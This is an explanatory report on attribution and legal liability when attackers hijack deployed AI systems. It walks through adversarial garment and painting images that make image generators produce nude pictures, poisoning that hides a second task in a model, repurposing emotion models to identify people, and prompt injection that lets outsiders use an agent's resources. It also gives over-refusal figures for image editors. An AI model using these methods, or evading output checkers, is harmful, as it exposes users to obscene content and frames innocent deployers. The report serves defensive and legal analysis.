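# Attribution and liability when an attacker hijacks a deployed AI model

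## Who is blamed when an outsider chooses a model's output

Many organisations offer the public AI systems that generate text or pictures. Outsiders have found ways to choose what these systems produce, and to pass off content from elsewhere as a system's work. In both cases, people first suspect the organisation whose name is on the service. Whether it deserves the blame is both a technical and a legal question.

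In a hypothetical case, a clothes shop runs a virtual fitting service. Shoppers upload a photograph of themselves and a picture of a coat, and get back an image of themselves wearing it. An attacker changes the pixels in a picture of a coat by amounts too small to see, then posts it on a website where people look for clothes. A shopper downloads the picture, uploads it with her own photograph, and receives a nude image of herself. Because the coat picture looks normal to her, she concludes that the shop's service makes nude images of its customers, and tells people so.

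The shop and the shopper are made up, but Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) used this technique in *Mind the Trojan Horse* to get a working try-on model to produce such images from altered garment pictures.

Five parties matter here. The attacker altered the picture. The shopper is an innocent user, meaning someone who triggers a harmful output without intending it or knowing why it appeared. The shop is the deployer, which offers an AI system to users under its own name. The developer is the company that trained the model, which is seldom the shop itself. The fifth party is the person harmed. In this story that is also the shopper, but it would be her sister if she had uploaded her sister's photograph. Other writers call the deployer the "model owner" or "service provider", and the European Union's AI Act divides the role between a "provider" and a "deployer". A hijack is any act by which an outsider,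 rather than the deployer, determines what the deployer's system produces.

### Three questions

Which system made an output, whose input determined it, and who is legally responsible for it are three separate questions. The fact that the shop's service produced the image does not by itself mean that the shop is to blame.

In the example, the shop's fitting service made the output, running a particular version of the developer's model. Identifying the system that made an output does not establish anything about who is at fault.

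Whose input determined the output is harder, because an output has many ingredients. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, describe AI systems as possible conduits for the training data, for the developers' choices in training, and for random variation. The nude image has the shopper's face because she supplied it, and the model could draw a naked body at all because of what the developer trained it on. So "the attacker determined it" cannot mean that the attacker supplied everything. It makes more sense to ask about the feature somebody is complaining of, and to see what happens to that feature when one input changes. Put a clean copy of the coat picture in place of the altered one, and the shopper gets a coat. Keep the altered picture and change the shopper, and the next customer gets a nude image of herself. The nudity follows the attacker's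 picture. (Since these systems have some randomness in them, a fair test would need several runs of each.)

According to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, and a claimant has to find a person or company instead. Possible defendants may include whoever trained the model, prepared the data, built the surrounding software or sold the package, as well as the end user. Choosing between several possible defendants is an old problem. In the negligence case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, where a snail turned up in a bottle of ginger beer, liability fell on the producer and not on the café that sold it. A shop with a hijacked fitting service may have had more control than a café selling a sealed bottle, because it may have chosen the settings and decided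 which pictures to accept and whether to check the results. That could weaken any attempt by the shop to compare itself to the retailer.

Small changes to the story can make the three answers differ. If the shopper knew what the altered picture would do and used it to get a nude image of her sister, the same system still made the image, but she chose the result and is an obvious person to answer for it. If there was no attacker and the model produced a nude from an ordinary picture, no outsider determined the result, and attention moves to the shop and the developer. In the original story the attacker chose the nudity, but the shop may still have to answer for it, alone or with the attacker, if it failed to take a precaution it should have taken.

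There may also be nobody who pays, if the attacker can't be traced and the shop and the developer were careful. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap", and adds that a gap is not automatically a defect, since the law already leaves some harms without a remedy. Whether a particular gap is acceptable depends on the reasons for imposing liability.

### Where the attacker acts

Security researchers usually sort attacks by what the attacker controls. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list four kinds of control over a system that generates content: over its training data, over the queries it receives, over outside resources such as web pages that it reads while running, and over the model's own parameters. For the purpose of assigning blame, a slightly different sorting works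 better, by the place where the attacker acts:

- On training data: the attacker slips doctored examples into the material a developer trains on, or publishes a ready-made model with the fault already in it.
- On an input the attacker submits: the attacker visits the fitting service as a customer, coaxes a nude image out of it and publishes the result as the shop's work.
- On an input planted for others to submit: the attacker leaves the altered coat picture where shoppers will find it.
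- On access credentials: the attacker steals the secret key that identifies the shop to the developer's computers, and makes images on the shop's account.
- On the provenance mark, after the fact: the attacker makes a nude image with other software and attaches the signal that says the shop's service made it.

The four kinds of control reasonably leave out stolen keys and false marks, because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. A thief can use a stolen key without knowing any statistics. A false mark is a hijack only in a loose sense, since the shop's system produced nothing, but it belongs with the others because the shop faces the same accusation.

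Where the attacker intervenes matters for blame because it determines who appears to have acted. If the attacker plants a picture, the records show an innocent shopper submitting it. If the attacker uses a stolen key, the records show the shop acting. Doctored training data leaves no suspicious request on the day of the harm, and the tampering may have happened before the shop had the model. The concern that a deployer could be blamed for an attacker's work dates back at least to 2021, when Salem, Backes and Zhang warned in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* that the owner of a poisoned model could be "framed" for offering illegal or unethical services.

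### Technical terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model treats it as something else. In the coat picture, for example, a person sees a coat, but the part of the system that turns pictures into numbers gives it numbers close to those of a nude photograph, and the rest of the system works from those numbers.

Prompt injection has a similar effect but uses words. An attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user or deployer had given them. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly to include instructions a user types in directly, and they call the hidden kind "indirect".

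A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Usually the person who submits it wants the forbidden output, and the word tends to suggest this. Chen and colleagues also call their attack a jailbreak, which can mislead, because the person who submits the picture wants a coat rather than the forbidden output.

A provenance mark is a signal attached to content that identifies the system that made it. It can be a watermark, which is a hidden signal in the content that a detector with a key can read, or signed metadata, which is a digitally signed record that travels with the file. Content Credentials, which follow a technical standard called C2PA, are signed metadata that record a file's origin and edits. Forgery means placing a deployer's mark on content its system did not make. A genuine mark helps establish which system made an image. It would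 not help the shop in the original story, because the shop's system did make the image and a genuine mark would show that.

An audit log is the deployer's stored record of inputs, outputs, accounts and system versions, and it can help show whose input determined an output. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes the log of exchanges between a person and an AI system as the primary evidence when courts divide responsibility for harm. Its cases concern AI agents that exceed their instructions or mislead the people relying on them, and none involves an outside attacker. An attacker makes the log harder to interpret. The fitting service's log would correctly record that the shopper's account uploaded the picture, but an expert could discover that someone had tampered with it only if the shop had also kept the picture itself.

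### Legal terms

The legal case against the attacker is fairly simple because the attacker acted on purpose, but finding the attacker is difficult. Claims against the shop or the developer will mostly be based on negligence, which is liability for careless conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury.

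The last of these has two parts. One is but-for cause, which means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Suppose the shop could have run a check that would have stopped nude images before customers saw them, but didn't. The shopper would not have seen the image if the shop had run the check or if the attacker had not made the alteration. Both are therefore but-for causes, and the test gives no basis for choosing between them. The test can also be hard to apply. The Law Commission warns that if nobody knows why a system produced an output, a claimant may struggle to prove that the harm depended on anything the defendant did.

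The law therefore also asks whether the connection is close enough, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. A defendant is normally liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have anticipated. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that passes every test and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant while cleaning. The makers need not have foreseen how the injury would happen, because injury to a child is a foreseeable risk of putting such a machine in a home. Even a very small risk can count. Similarly, the shop need not have heard of altered coat pictures if it could have anticipated that a service which redraws customers' bodies might draw them naked. Even then, the shop is not liable if it took all reasonable precautions, because it breached no duty.

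An intervening act is a later act by another person that may break the legal chain of causation between a defendant and a harm. The typical example is deliberate wrongdoing by a stranger. In a decision that the law firm HSF Kramer reported in May 2026, the English Court of Appeal held that fraudsters had broken the chain between a defendant's breach of contract and the loss. A shop whose model was hijacked would want to argue that its attacker also broke the chain. That argument is harder to make when the attacker altered the picture before the shopper uploaded it, because the shop's failure to check the picture came after the attacker's act. The shopper's lawyers would argue that the purpose of the check was to stop such an attack.

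Under strict liability for defective products, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under the American rules that the Congressional Research Service describes, the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than a customer can. The shop can still dispute whether vulnerability to a doctored picture is a defect, and whether the defect or the attacker caused the harm. It may also be able to argue that an online fitting service is not a product. That argument has some support in English law. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of work by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, strict liability probably applies to AI mainly where the AI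 is built into a physical product.

### The false excuse

If the law excuses deployers whose models were hijacked, other deployers have a reason to say that theirs were too. A shop might license a poor model, skip the testing, and claim that hackers are attacking its customers when the first nude image appears. California's AB 316, as Yao describes it, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. But a deployer that blames an attacker is claiming that another person caused the output, which is sometimes true, and a rule against the autonomy defence does not prevent that claim.

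The output alone also does not show who is to blame. In Chen and colleagues' virtual fitting test, a safety checker flagged as unsafe 83.3% of the images made from altered garment pictures and 5.4% of those made from unaltered ones. Some of that 5.4% may be the checker's own mistakes, but an unsafe image does not prove an attack. Even proof of an attack would not clear the shop, because the attacker may have succeeded only through the shop's carelessness.

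To test the shop's story, someone would have to recover the coat picture, check it for tampering, and run both it and a clean copy through the version of the system used originally. The shopper may still have the file. The shop or its suppliers have the old version of the system and the log showing which file went into it, and the shop has an interest in the result.

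## Models poisoned to perform a hidden task

When an attacker tampers with the training data, there is no altered picture to find and examine. The attack that Salem and colleagues described in 2021 makes a model do a second job for the attacker while still doing its ordinary job well, whereas attacks on training data often aim to make a model less accurate. They warn that the model's owner could be framed for the second job, which might be illegal. One of their examples is an ordinary image classifier that also recognises faces in pornographic films.

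### How the attacker hides the task

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Suppose the clothes shop uses one to sort garment pictures into ten types, and an attacker wants it to recognise ten people as well. Slipping labelled photographs of faces into the training data might work, but anyone who looked through the data would notice them. The attack therefore takes four steps:

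1. The attacker pairs the two lists of labels. The first person goes with "coat", the second with "shirt", and so on. The pairs need not make sense, as long as they stay the same.
2. The attacker disguises the faces. A program called the Camouflager takes a garment picture and a photograph of a face, and produces a picture that looks like the garment to a person but resembles the face to an image-recognition model.
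3. The attacker adds the disguised pictures to the training data, each with the garment label that stands for the person, and waits for somebody to train the model.
4. To identify someone in a new photograph, the attacker disguises it, submits it through the shop's public interface, receives the answer "coat", and looks up which person "coat" stands for.

The Camouflager learns by making this sum as small as possible, where g is the garment picture, f the face and d the disguised picture:

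|d − g| + |F(d) − F(f)|

The first term measures how far the disguised picture differs from the garment, pixel by pixel. The second uses F, a publicly available model that turns pictures into lists of numbers, to measure how far the disguised picture's numbers differ from the face's. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the shop's own model. When the two kinds of picture are hard to tell apart, a variant called Adverse Chameleon subtracts a third term, |F(d) − F(g)|, which pushes the disguised picture's numbers away from the garment's.

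The experiments used harmless stand-ins for the illegal task. Salem and colleagues hid a task, reading handwritten digits, in a model that sorts small pictures of animals and vehicles. The hidden task succeeded 99% of the time, and accuracy on the ordinary task fell by only half a percentage point, to 89.2%. In a model that sorts celebrity photographs by whether the person wears make-up, smiles and has an open mouth, the digit task succeeded 99.5% of the time and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. Hiding the celebrity task in the animals-and-vehicles model was harder. Salem and colleagues mostly give its success rate as 73.7%, though one passage says 56.8%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

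These attacks required many disguised pictures, so someone who contributes only a few pictures to a large collection could not carry them out. The main experiments added 40,000 disguised pictures to a training set of 50,000 or fewer. For the digits, 10,000 were enough, but that was still 17% of all the pictures. The disguised pictures also had visible flaws, and the hidden task could not have more categories than the ordinary one.

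### Later attacks and defences

Later researchers removed several of these limits. Si, Backes and colleagues (2023), in *Two-in-One*, hid a classifier's answer in the wording of a translation. The attacker divides 232 very common German words into two groups, one for "positive" and one for "negative". The attacker then translates English reviews into German with a public translation service and uses a language model to reword each translation with more words from the group that matches the review's sentiment. After training on these pairs, the hijacked translator gives passable translations of new reviews, and the attacker counts the words from each group to get the answer. The answer was correct 84.63% of the time for sentiment and 93.30% for news topics. The attacker doesn't have to disguise the English text, so the owner's log would contain only ordinary sentences and their translations.

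In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) blended sentences into images so that an image classifier could perform hidden text tasks. It sorted Chinese news articles by subject with a success rate of 94% or 95%, and guessed the star rating of written reviews correctly between 65% and 68% of the time, against 20% for chance. The attack used 5,000 poisoned images. In the smallest of the three main tests, this equaled the number of clean images, so the amount of poisoned data could make the attack noticeable even though the images were disguised.

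Hijacking is much easier for an attacker who runs the training. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a contractor who trains a model for a company, and a seller who uploads a finished model to an online marketplace. Either can keep a private final layer that converts the model's ordinary scores into answers to the hidden task. The company receives a model that behaves normally, and the hidden task can now have more categories than the ordinary one. Hijacked models kept about 98% of their normal accuracy. On the hidden task, they mostly reached over 85% of the accuracy of a model trained only for that task, and over 60% in the hardest cases. The researchers also tried the 2021 attacks on a new pair of tasks, hiding street-number recognition in a model for handwritten digits, and got less than 10% on the same relative measure. They had rebuilt those attacks from the published description,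 so their version may be faulty, but the 2021 results may also not carry over to other data.

*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) sharply reduced the amount of poisoned data the attack requires. It exploits distilled datasets, tiny artificial collections that stand in for large real ones and reduce the computing needed for training. The attacker disguises pictures much as before, cuts out the most realistic patches, and joins four of them into each new image. A further adjustment makes a model trained on the small set develop in nearly the same way as one trained on all the disguised pictures. With 50 images per category, the attack succeeded over 96% of the time on hidden tasks with ten categories and over 64% of the time on those with a hundred. Mixing in real pictures did little to stop it until they made up more than 70% of the training data. The attack depends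 on a victim who trains mainly on a stranger's distilled data and accepts the weak model that results. In one test the hijacked model scored about 68% on its ordinary task, compared with about 88% for He and colleagues' normal models.

Defences against hidden tasks have tended to damage the model's ordinary performance too. Salem and colleagues passed images through a program that removes noise, which reduced performance on the hidden tasks almost to chance but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 40 points. Zhang and colleagues discarded training pictures that lay too far from the average of their category. This also reduced the attack nearly to chance, but it lowered ordinary performance by about 15% and requires data already known to be clean. Shi and colleagues added noise during training and found that any amount large enough to stop the hidden task also ruined the ordinary one. They write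 that no dedicated defences exist, although they cite STDLens, a 2023 method for protecting object detectors that several parties train together. An owner who did not use these defences was therefore not obviously careless. It would be easier to criticise an owner who trained on a dataset from an unknown uploader without asking where it came from.

### Hijacking without access to training

*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker may not need to poison a model to make it perform a hidden task. For example, an attacker can identify people using a model that a reputable company trained to recognise emotions. The model gives each photograph a score for each emotion, and photographs of the same person tend to get similar scores because the model also picks up things like glasses. The attacker runs at least one photograph of each person of interest through the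 model and stores the scores with the person's name. To identify someone in a new photograph, the attacker gets its scores and finds the closest stored set. An attacker with full access to the model can instead compare the numbers from its inner layers, which usually works better.

In a test with 40 people, the two most vulnerable of four emotion models identified the right person more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. A model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays could be used to tell viral from bacterial infections with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Models that estimate age identified a person's gender correctly only 55% to 63% of the time, little better than chance. Ghorbel and colleagues ran the experiments on Amazon's cloud service, using only their own models.

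In the first of two scenarios, an outsider uses the model through its public interface and frames the owner. This works only if the interface returns the full list of scores, not just the top answer. In the second, the owner is the wrongdoer. A company or public authority buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted supplier, connects it to its security cameras, and secretly uses it to track members of a minority. The owner changes neither the model nor the camera images. If an inspector asks, the owner can point to the supplier and to the model's approved purpose.

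The second scenario is more convincing because the buyer has the model's internal values, the camera pictures and a reason to keep quiet. The supplier's good reputation shows that the model was sound on delivery, but not what the buyer did with its output. Evidence of misuse would be in the buyer's other files, such as the reference photographs, the stored scores and the program that compares them. Ghorbel and colleagues argue that this is a problem for the EU AI Act, which they say judges risk by the task a developer trained a model to do.

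The defences also do less against a dishonest owner. Shrinking one pneumonia model cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 54% for someone who sees only the scores, but only from 79% to 76% for someone who sees the model's internal values. A second defence, training the model to be bad at the unwanted task, lowered one emotion model's accuracy from 94% to 67%, while the attack's success rate rose from 29% to 33%.

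### Free use of the owner's computing

Salem and colleagues name a second harm, "parasitic computing", in which the attacker runs a service on a model that someone else pays to host. They put the cost of hosting a model in Europe at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour. Si and colleagues give a price of $5 for predictions on a thousand texts. The saving looks small for the models in these experiments, because the attacker still has to build the disguising program and an ordinary computer can run a classifier of this size.

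The harm is more serious with AI agents, which can use their owner's computers, passwords and budgets. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) reports attacks that let outsiders use these resources for their own purposes. The attacks succeeded against the agent software OpenClaw 84.1% of the time on average, and more than 68% of the time for each of six kinds of resource. The best defence reduced the average to 23.6%, and the agent still completed 89.3% of its legitimate tasks. These attacks do not require poisoned training data, and neither does stealing an access key, which gives the thief more direct use of the owner's computing.

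The records may also point to the wrong person. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes an agent on a shared supercomputer whose user asks it to find out why a job failed. An attacker has planted text in the job's log that leads the agent to start an unrelated job. The user's account has permission to start jobs, so the system may record only permitted activity by that user.

### Would an investigator blame the owner?

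The six papers on hidden tasks measure how well the model performs the hidden task and, where the attacker interferes with training, how much its performance on the ordinary task drops. None of them measures whether an investigator would blame the owner, and they offer only assertions on that point. Zhang and colleagues write that a single successful case might be enough to hold an owner accountable, even if the model performs the hidden task badly. Shi and colleagues warn of legal liability, as do He and colleagues, but neither group tests the warning on a lawyer, a regulator or a member of the public.

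The 2021 attack's design makes framing harder than it sounds. Salem and colleagues wanted the hijacked model to give random answers to any input that lacks the disguise, since this helps keep the hidden task secret. In their tests, the model was about 10% accurate on undisguised handwritten digits, the same as guessing. So if an investigator submitted a photograph of a face to the shop's classifier, it would return a meaningless garment label. Even a disguised face would only get the label "coat". To show that the model recognises people, an accuser has to supply the Camouflager and the table of labels, and the investigator will ask where they came from.

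An attacker could get round this by running a public website that identifies faces and secretly sends each one to the shop's model. Si and colleagues imagine a similar scheme, in which a public competition uses a hijacked model to grade how toxic a text is. News reports might then name the shop before anyone had investigated. But whoever runs the website or competition holds the key to the hidden task. This does not clear the shop, which might have planted the task itself and given the key to a partner.

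In SnatchML, Ghorbel and colleagues found that even untrained networks with random weights could sort images better than chance, so a model's ability to tell faces apart does not prove that anyone trained it to. A fairer test would give the disguised faces to both the suspect model and a clean model of the same design. If the suspect model returned the matching labels 99% of the time and the clean one only 10%, that would show that someone had trained the suspect model to do the task.

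Researchers could test the framing claim directly by giving investigators poisoned models, along with the logs and training files that a business normally keeps. Outsiders would have poisoned some of the models, and the owners would have poisoned the rest. The researchers would count how often the investigators blamed the right party.

### Finding out who poisoned the data

Even after proving that someone planted a hidden task, an investigator needs the training files and a record of where each batch came from to identify who did it. The investigator can then retrain the model without one supplier's batch and check whether the hidden task disappears. Retraining takes little compute for a small classifier but could take a great deal for a large model. The test also identifies only a batch and perhaps the account that uploaded it, which may be under a false name.

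If the poison came from a public dataset, other companies probably used the same dataset. Finding the same hidden task in their models would suggest the shop was one victim among several. If a dishonest contractor poisoned the model, the company may have no record of the training. It can still protect itself by keeping a copy of the data it sent, because a new model trained on that data should lack the hidden task.

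*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends checksums and digital signatures at each stage of a model's development. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. These measures can show that someone replaced a finished model, but not that the training data was clean, since a developer can sign a poisoned model in good faith. One person may have supplied the poisoned data and another the tampered training software that strengthens a hidden fault, as *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes. The attacker may also have acted outside training. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) describes attacks through third-party add-ons that alter a language model's behaviour while it runs. An investigator would therefore need to know what data the model was trained on and which software and add-ons its owner was using.

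## Altered pictures that make innocent users trigger obscene images

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data or add-ons can still choose what it produces by altering a picture that someone else will submit, as with the coat picture in the try-on example. Chen and colleagues designed this attack for the image prompt adapter, which lets an image generator take a picture as part of its instructions.

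### How a picture becomes an instruction

The generators in these experiments are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture remains. At every step it uses the user's text, which an encoder has already turned into lists of numbers. Cross-attention layers determine which parts of the text affect each part of the picture.

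Words are a poor way to describe a particular coat, so the adapter adds a second route. An image encoder turns the coat picture into numbers, a small network converts them into a form the generator can use, and extra cross-attention layers feed them in beside the text. Each layer then passes on this sum:

text part + λ × picture part

The user or the service sets the weight λ. When λ is zero, the picture has no effect on the output. As λ rises, the output follows the picture more closely and the text less.

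The image encoder is usually a version of CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. Anyone can download these encoders. They give similar numbers to pictures with similar content, and the attack depends on altering a picture so that its numbers no longer match its content.

### From download to complaint

In the try-on example the bait is a picture of a coat, but it could be a famous painting, which people may download to copy the painter's style. Chen and colleagues expect anyone who submits such a picture and gets an obscene image to publicly accuse the service of being biased towards obscenity. The attacker never has to contact the service or publish an obscene image, and can reach more people by uploading more pictures or buying search advertisements.

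Chen and colleagues examined the written prompts from five earlier attacks and found that they would work poorly if an attacker planted them in place of altered pictures. Many contain invented words, such as "grponypui", or openly sexual ones. Few people would paste these into an image generator, and those who did would have little reason to complain about the result. Other prompts read normally but mention Adam and Eve or Michelangelo, so a nude image would be a reasonable response.

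Odd text is also easy for a service to catch. *AdvI2I* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of adversarial prompt against a filter that rejects improbable strings of words. The filter lowered the prompts' success rate by about 58 percentage points on average.

### How the alteration works

The attacker looks for an altered picture that solves this problem:

minimise dist( f(x′), f(t) ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

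Here x is the original coat picture, x′ is the altered one, and t is the attacker's target, an obscene picture. The numbers that the encoder f gives to the altered picture and the target are f(x′) and f(t), and dist measures how far apart they are. The second half of the line keeps the change small. In it, ‖x′ − x‖ is the largest change to any colour value in any pixel, and ε is the most the attacker allows. In the main tests ε was 8/255, so no colour value moved by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Chen and colleagues admit that this can leave faint noise in flat areas of a picture.

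They measured distance in two ways, by the average squared difference between the numbers and by cosine similarity, which compares only the direction in which two lists of numbers point. Cosine similarity usually worked better, sometimes by a lot. With the Kolors generator at full weight, 69.9% of outputs contained nudity when the attack used cosine similarity, compared with 13.6% when it used squared differences.

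The formula contains only the encoder, not the generator, the user's text or the weight, so access to a public encoder is enough. The adapter encodes the picture first, so an altered coat picture whose numbers nearly match the target's has nearly the same effect on every later step. The attacker can alter the picture on a private computer without sending the shop any requests, so the shop's audit log will contain no trace of the preparation.

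Keeping the encoder secret gives some protection. Chen and colleagues altered pictures using one encoder and tested them on generators that used another. Even with changes twice as large as before, at most 3.9% of outputs contained nudity. But when they applied a known technique for making alterations carry over between models, the highest rate rose to 36.4%.

### Results on twelve combinations

The experiments tested twelve combinations of generator, encoder and adapter on three tasks. Five combinations made new pictures from text and a painting, six replaced faces in portraits, and one fitted garments. Each test of altered pictures used 1,000 outputs.

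For the painting task, the table gives the lowest and highest nudity rates among the five combinations, using cosine similarity. NudeNet, an automatic detector, checked for exposed body parts.

| Adapter weight | Nudity with clean paintings | Nudity with altered paintings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3% to 1.4% | 2.2% to 20.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.2% to 0.6% | 22.4% to 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.1% to 0.9% | 57.3% to 83.1% |
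| 1.00 | 0.0% to 2.0% | 54.1% to 81.4% |

The weight makes a large difference, and an innocent user may raise it to get closer to the style of the painting. The slight fall at the top setting is probably a measurement error, because image quality drops at high weights and NudeNet misses more nudity in poor images. In a separate check, NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of nude images. Smaller alterations were harder to see but worked less often. When no colour value could move by more than 2, nudity appeared in 5.6% to 25.0% of outputs at full weight.

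The face-swapping tests used a frightening skull-like face from a comic as the target, rather than nudity, and measured how closely the output resembled it. In one case the altered portrait produced a slightly closer match than the skull face itself did. Results were less consistent for combinations that also used a separate face-recognition model, and the alteration sometimes had almost no effect if the attacker had worked on the wrong encoder. The evidence on obscene images therefore comes from six of the twelve combinations.

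The garment test used IDM-VTON, a published virtual try-on model whose adapter weight is normally 1. NudeNet found nudity in 0.2% of outputs from clean garment pictures and 56.2% of outputs from altered ones. Submitting the obscene target picture directly raised the figure to 93.6%. The attack worked even though the attacker could not access another component of IDM-VTON, which captures the garment's texture. Chen and colleagues also got a nude image from the model's public online demonstration, using an altered garment picture and a computer-generated person. They report that the attack succeeded against the Kolors web service as well.

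Whether a nude image is probably the work of an attacker depends on how common altered pictures are, as well as on these two rates. If one submitted garment picture in 10,000 is altered, 10,000 requests would produce about 20 nude images from clean pictures and, on average, about 0.5 from the altered one. At these rates, attacks would account for most of the nude images only if more than about one picture in 280 were altered. The clean rate is uncertain because it rests on two images in a thousand, both of which could be mistakes by the detector, so a shop would need to measure its own rate.

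Better models may be more exposed to this attack, because a model that follows its input more faithfully also follows a disguised input more faithfully. When Chen and colleagues tried an older method of using pictures as prompts, their altered pictures produced nudity only 12.6% of the time. Even the obscene picture they were made to imitate produced it only 15.6% of the time, because the older method was bad at copying any complicated picture.

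### Filters, erasure and sturdier encoders

A service could check incoming pictures. Chen and colleagues measured how similar each picture's numerical representation was to that of the word "nudity". For one combination, clean paintings scored 0.169 on average and altered ones 0.296, with little spread in either group, so a threshold between them would catch most of the altered pictures. They did not report how many it would catch, or how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. The check also has to look for a particular concept, and an attacker may choose one other than nudity.

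Checking the output instead lets the service examine what the customer is about to see. But output checkers make mistakes that attackers can exploit. One altered picture got a nude past the checker on the Kolors web service about 60% of the time.

Concept erasure tries to stop the generator from drawing nudity, whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested several methods:

- ESD-u retrains part of the generator. The attack still produced nudity nearly 80% of the time when the adapter's weight was high.
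- Safe Latent Diffusion steers each picture away from forbidden ideas while the generator is making it. Its strongest settings reduced nudity, but partly by ignoring the user's picture, including when the picture was clean.
- SAFREE, which also acts during generation, cut nudity at full weight from 54.1% to 22.5%. A second checker, which judges the whole image, still flagged 63.8% of outputs as unsafe.
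- SafeGen blurs nude bodies. NudeNet found nudity in 16.6% of its outputs at full weight, but the whole-image checker flagged 95.7%, and some of the blurred bodies were still recognisable.

Even when erasure removes the nudity, the customer does not get a picture of her coat, because the generator is still working from the wrong numbers and most of the information about the coat has been lost. Filters also leave her without the picture, since they can only refuse.

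Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal may still achieve what the attacker wanted. If a shopper submits a picture of a coat and the service tells her that it blocked an obscene result, she learns that it made one but still has no reason to suspect the picture. This is a good argument against messages that mention obscenity, but it is weaker against others. The Kolors service replies "Process failed", which gives no reason. A shop might also tell her that it could not use this garment picture and suggest another copy, which would direct her attention to the picture. Chen and colleagues did not test how users interpret any of these messages.

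Image services also refuse requests when there is no attack. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, sent safe pictures to two commercial image editors with neutral requests, such as improving the brightness. Google's Gemini refused 10.6% of these requests and OpenAI's GPT Image refused 6.8%. This is partly because many of the pictures touched on sensitive themes. With everyday pictures, refusals of harmless requests fell to 3.6% and 0.7%. If refusals are this common, a user may blame an over-cautious filter for a refusal that an attack caused.

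Chen and colleagues prefer to repair the encoder. In adversarial training, a developer shows the encoder altered pictures and teaches it to give them nearly the same numbers as the originals. They replaced IDM-VTON's encoder with one trained using a version of this method called FARE. The share of altered garment pictures that produced nudity fell from 56.2% to 1.2%. The whole-image checker flagged 7.8% of outputs, compared with 5.6% for clean pictures. The outputs also stayed close to what the original model makes from clean garments, with a similarity score of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Of the defences tested, only this one usually gives the shopper a picture with the coat she chose.

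The new encoder worked less well in other tasks. In the painting task, the whole-image checker still flagged up to 33.8% of outputs from altered pictures, compared with at most 12.5% from clean ones. In the face-swapping task, the new encoder made ordinary results worse. For one combination, the score for resemblance to the user's submitted face fell from 0.41 to 0.29, probably because the training pictures included few faces. Attackers may also find kinds of alteration that the training didn't cover. A shop that rents a finished service can't replace the encoder, so this precaution is mostly for the developer to take.

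### Altering the picture of the person

An attacker can also alter the picture that the user wants to edit, rather than a second picture that guides the edit through an image prompt adapter. To do this, Zeng and colleagues first compare the numbers that represent ordinary text prompts with those for the same prompts plus a sexual word. The average difference represents nudity. They then train a program to alter pictures so that an editing model, given a harmless request, produces roughly what it would if that difference were added to the request. The trained program can alter new pictures without further training.

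The attack succeeded 81.5% of the time on InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures from written instructions, and 82.5% on a version of Stable Diffusion that redraws a chosen area. These figures are not comparable with those for the adapter, because the main tests allowed changes eight times as large. The pictures came from the "sexy" category of an online collection, the detector counted bare male chests as nudity, and Zeng and colleagues give no rate for the unaltered pictures.

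Zeng and colleagues found that an output checker reduced the attack's success rates on the two models to 18.0% and 10.5%. When they trained the program to avoid that checker as well, the rates went back up to 70.5% and 72.0%. A defence's success against one version of an attack may therefore not predict how well it works against the next. They also tested adding random noise to the incoming picture, which had only a modest effect.

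The attack also worked on models that the program had not been trained on. It succeeded 74.0% of the time on a version of FLUX, a newer generator, but only 34.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.0. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower on Stable Diffusion 3.0 because its developer had removed explicit pictures from the training data. If they are right, a developer's choice of training data partly determines what an outsider can make the model produce, even though the outsider decides when the model produces it.

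Removing the text box and using a fixed request is not enough to protect a service, as Wang, Ge and Wang (2025) showed in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*. They altered only the picture and kept the requests fixed and harmless, such as changing the colour of some clothes to black. One checker flagged sexual content in 80.0% of outputs from an early version of Stable Diffusion, and a second checker flagged 48.0%. On the most resistant of the four models, the figures were 50.0% and 24.0%. The attack needs access to the whole model, and its formula sets no explicit limit on how much the picture may change.

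Neither method fits the try-on example well, because the picture being edited is the shopper's own photograph, which an attacker rarely has a chance to alter. Both methods fit better when people download a picture of someone else, such as a celebrity, and ask a service to change the background.

### Current image editors

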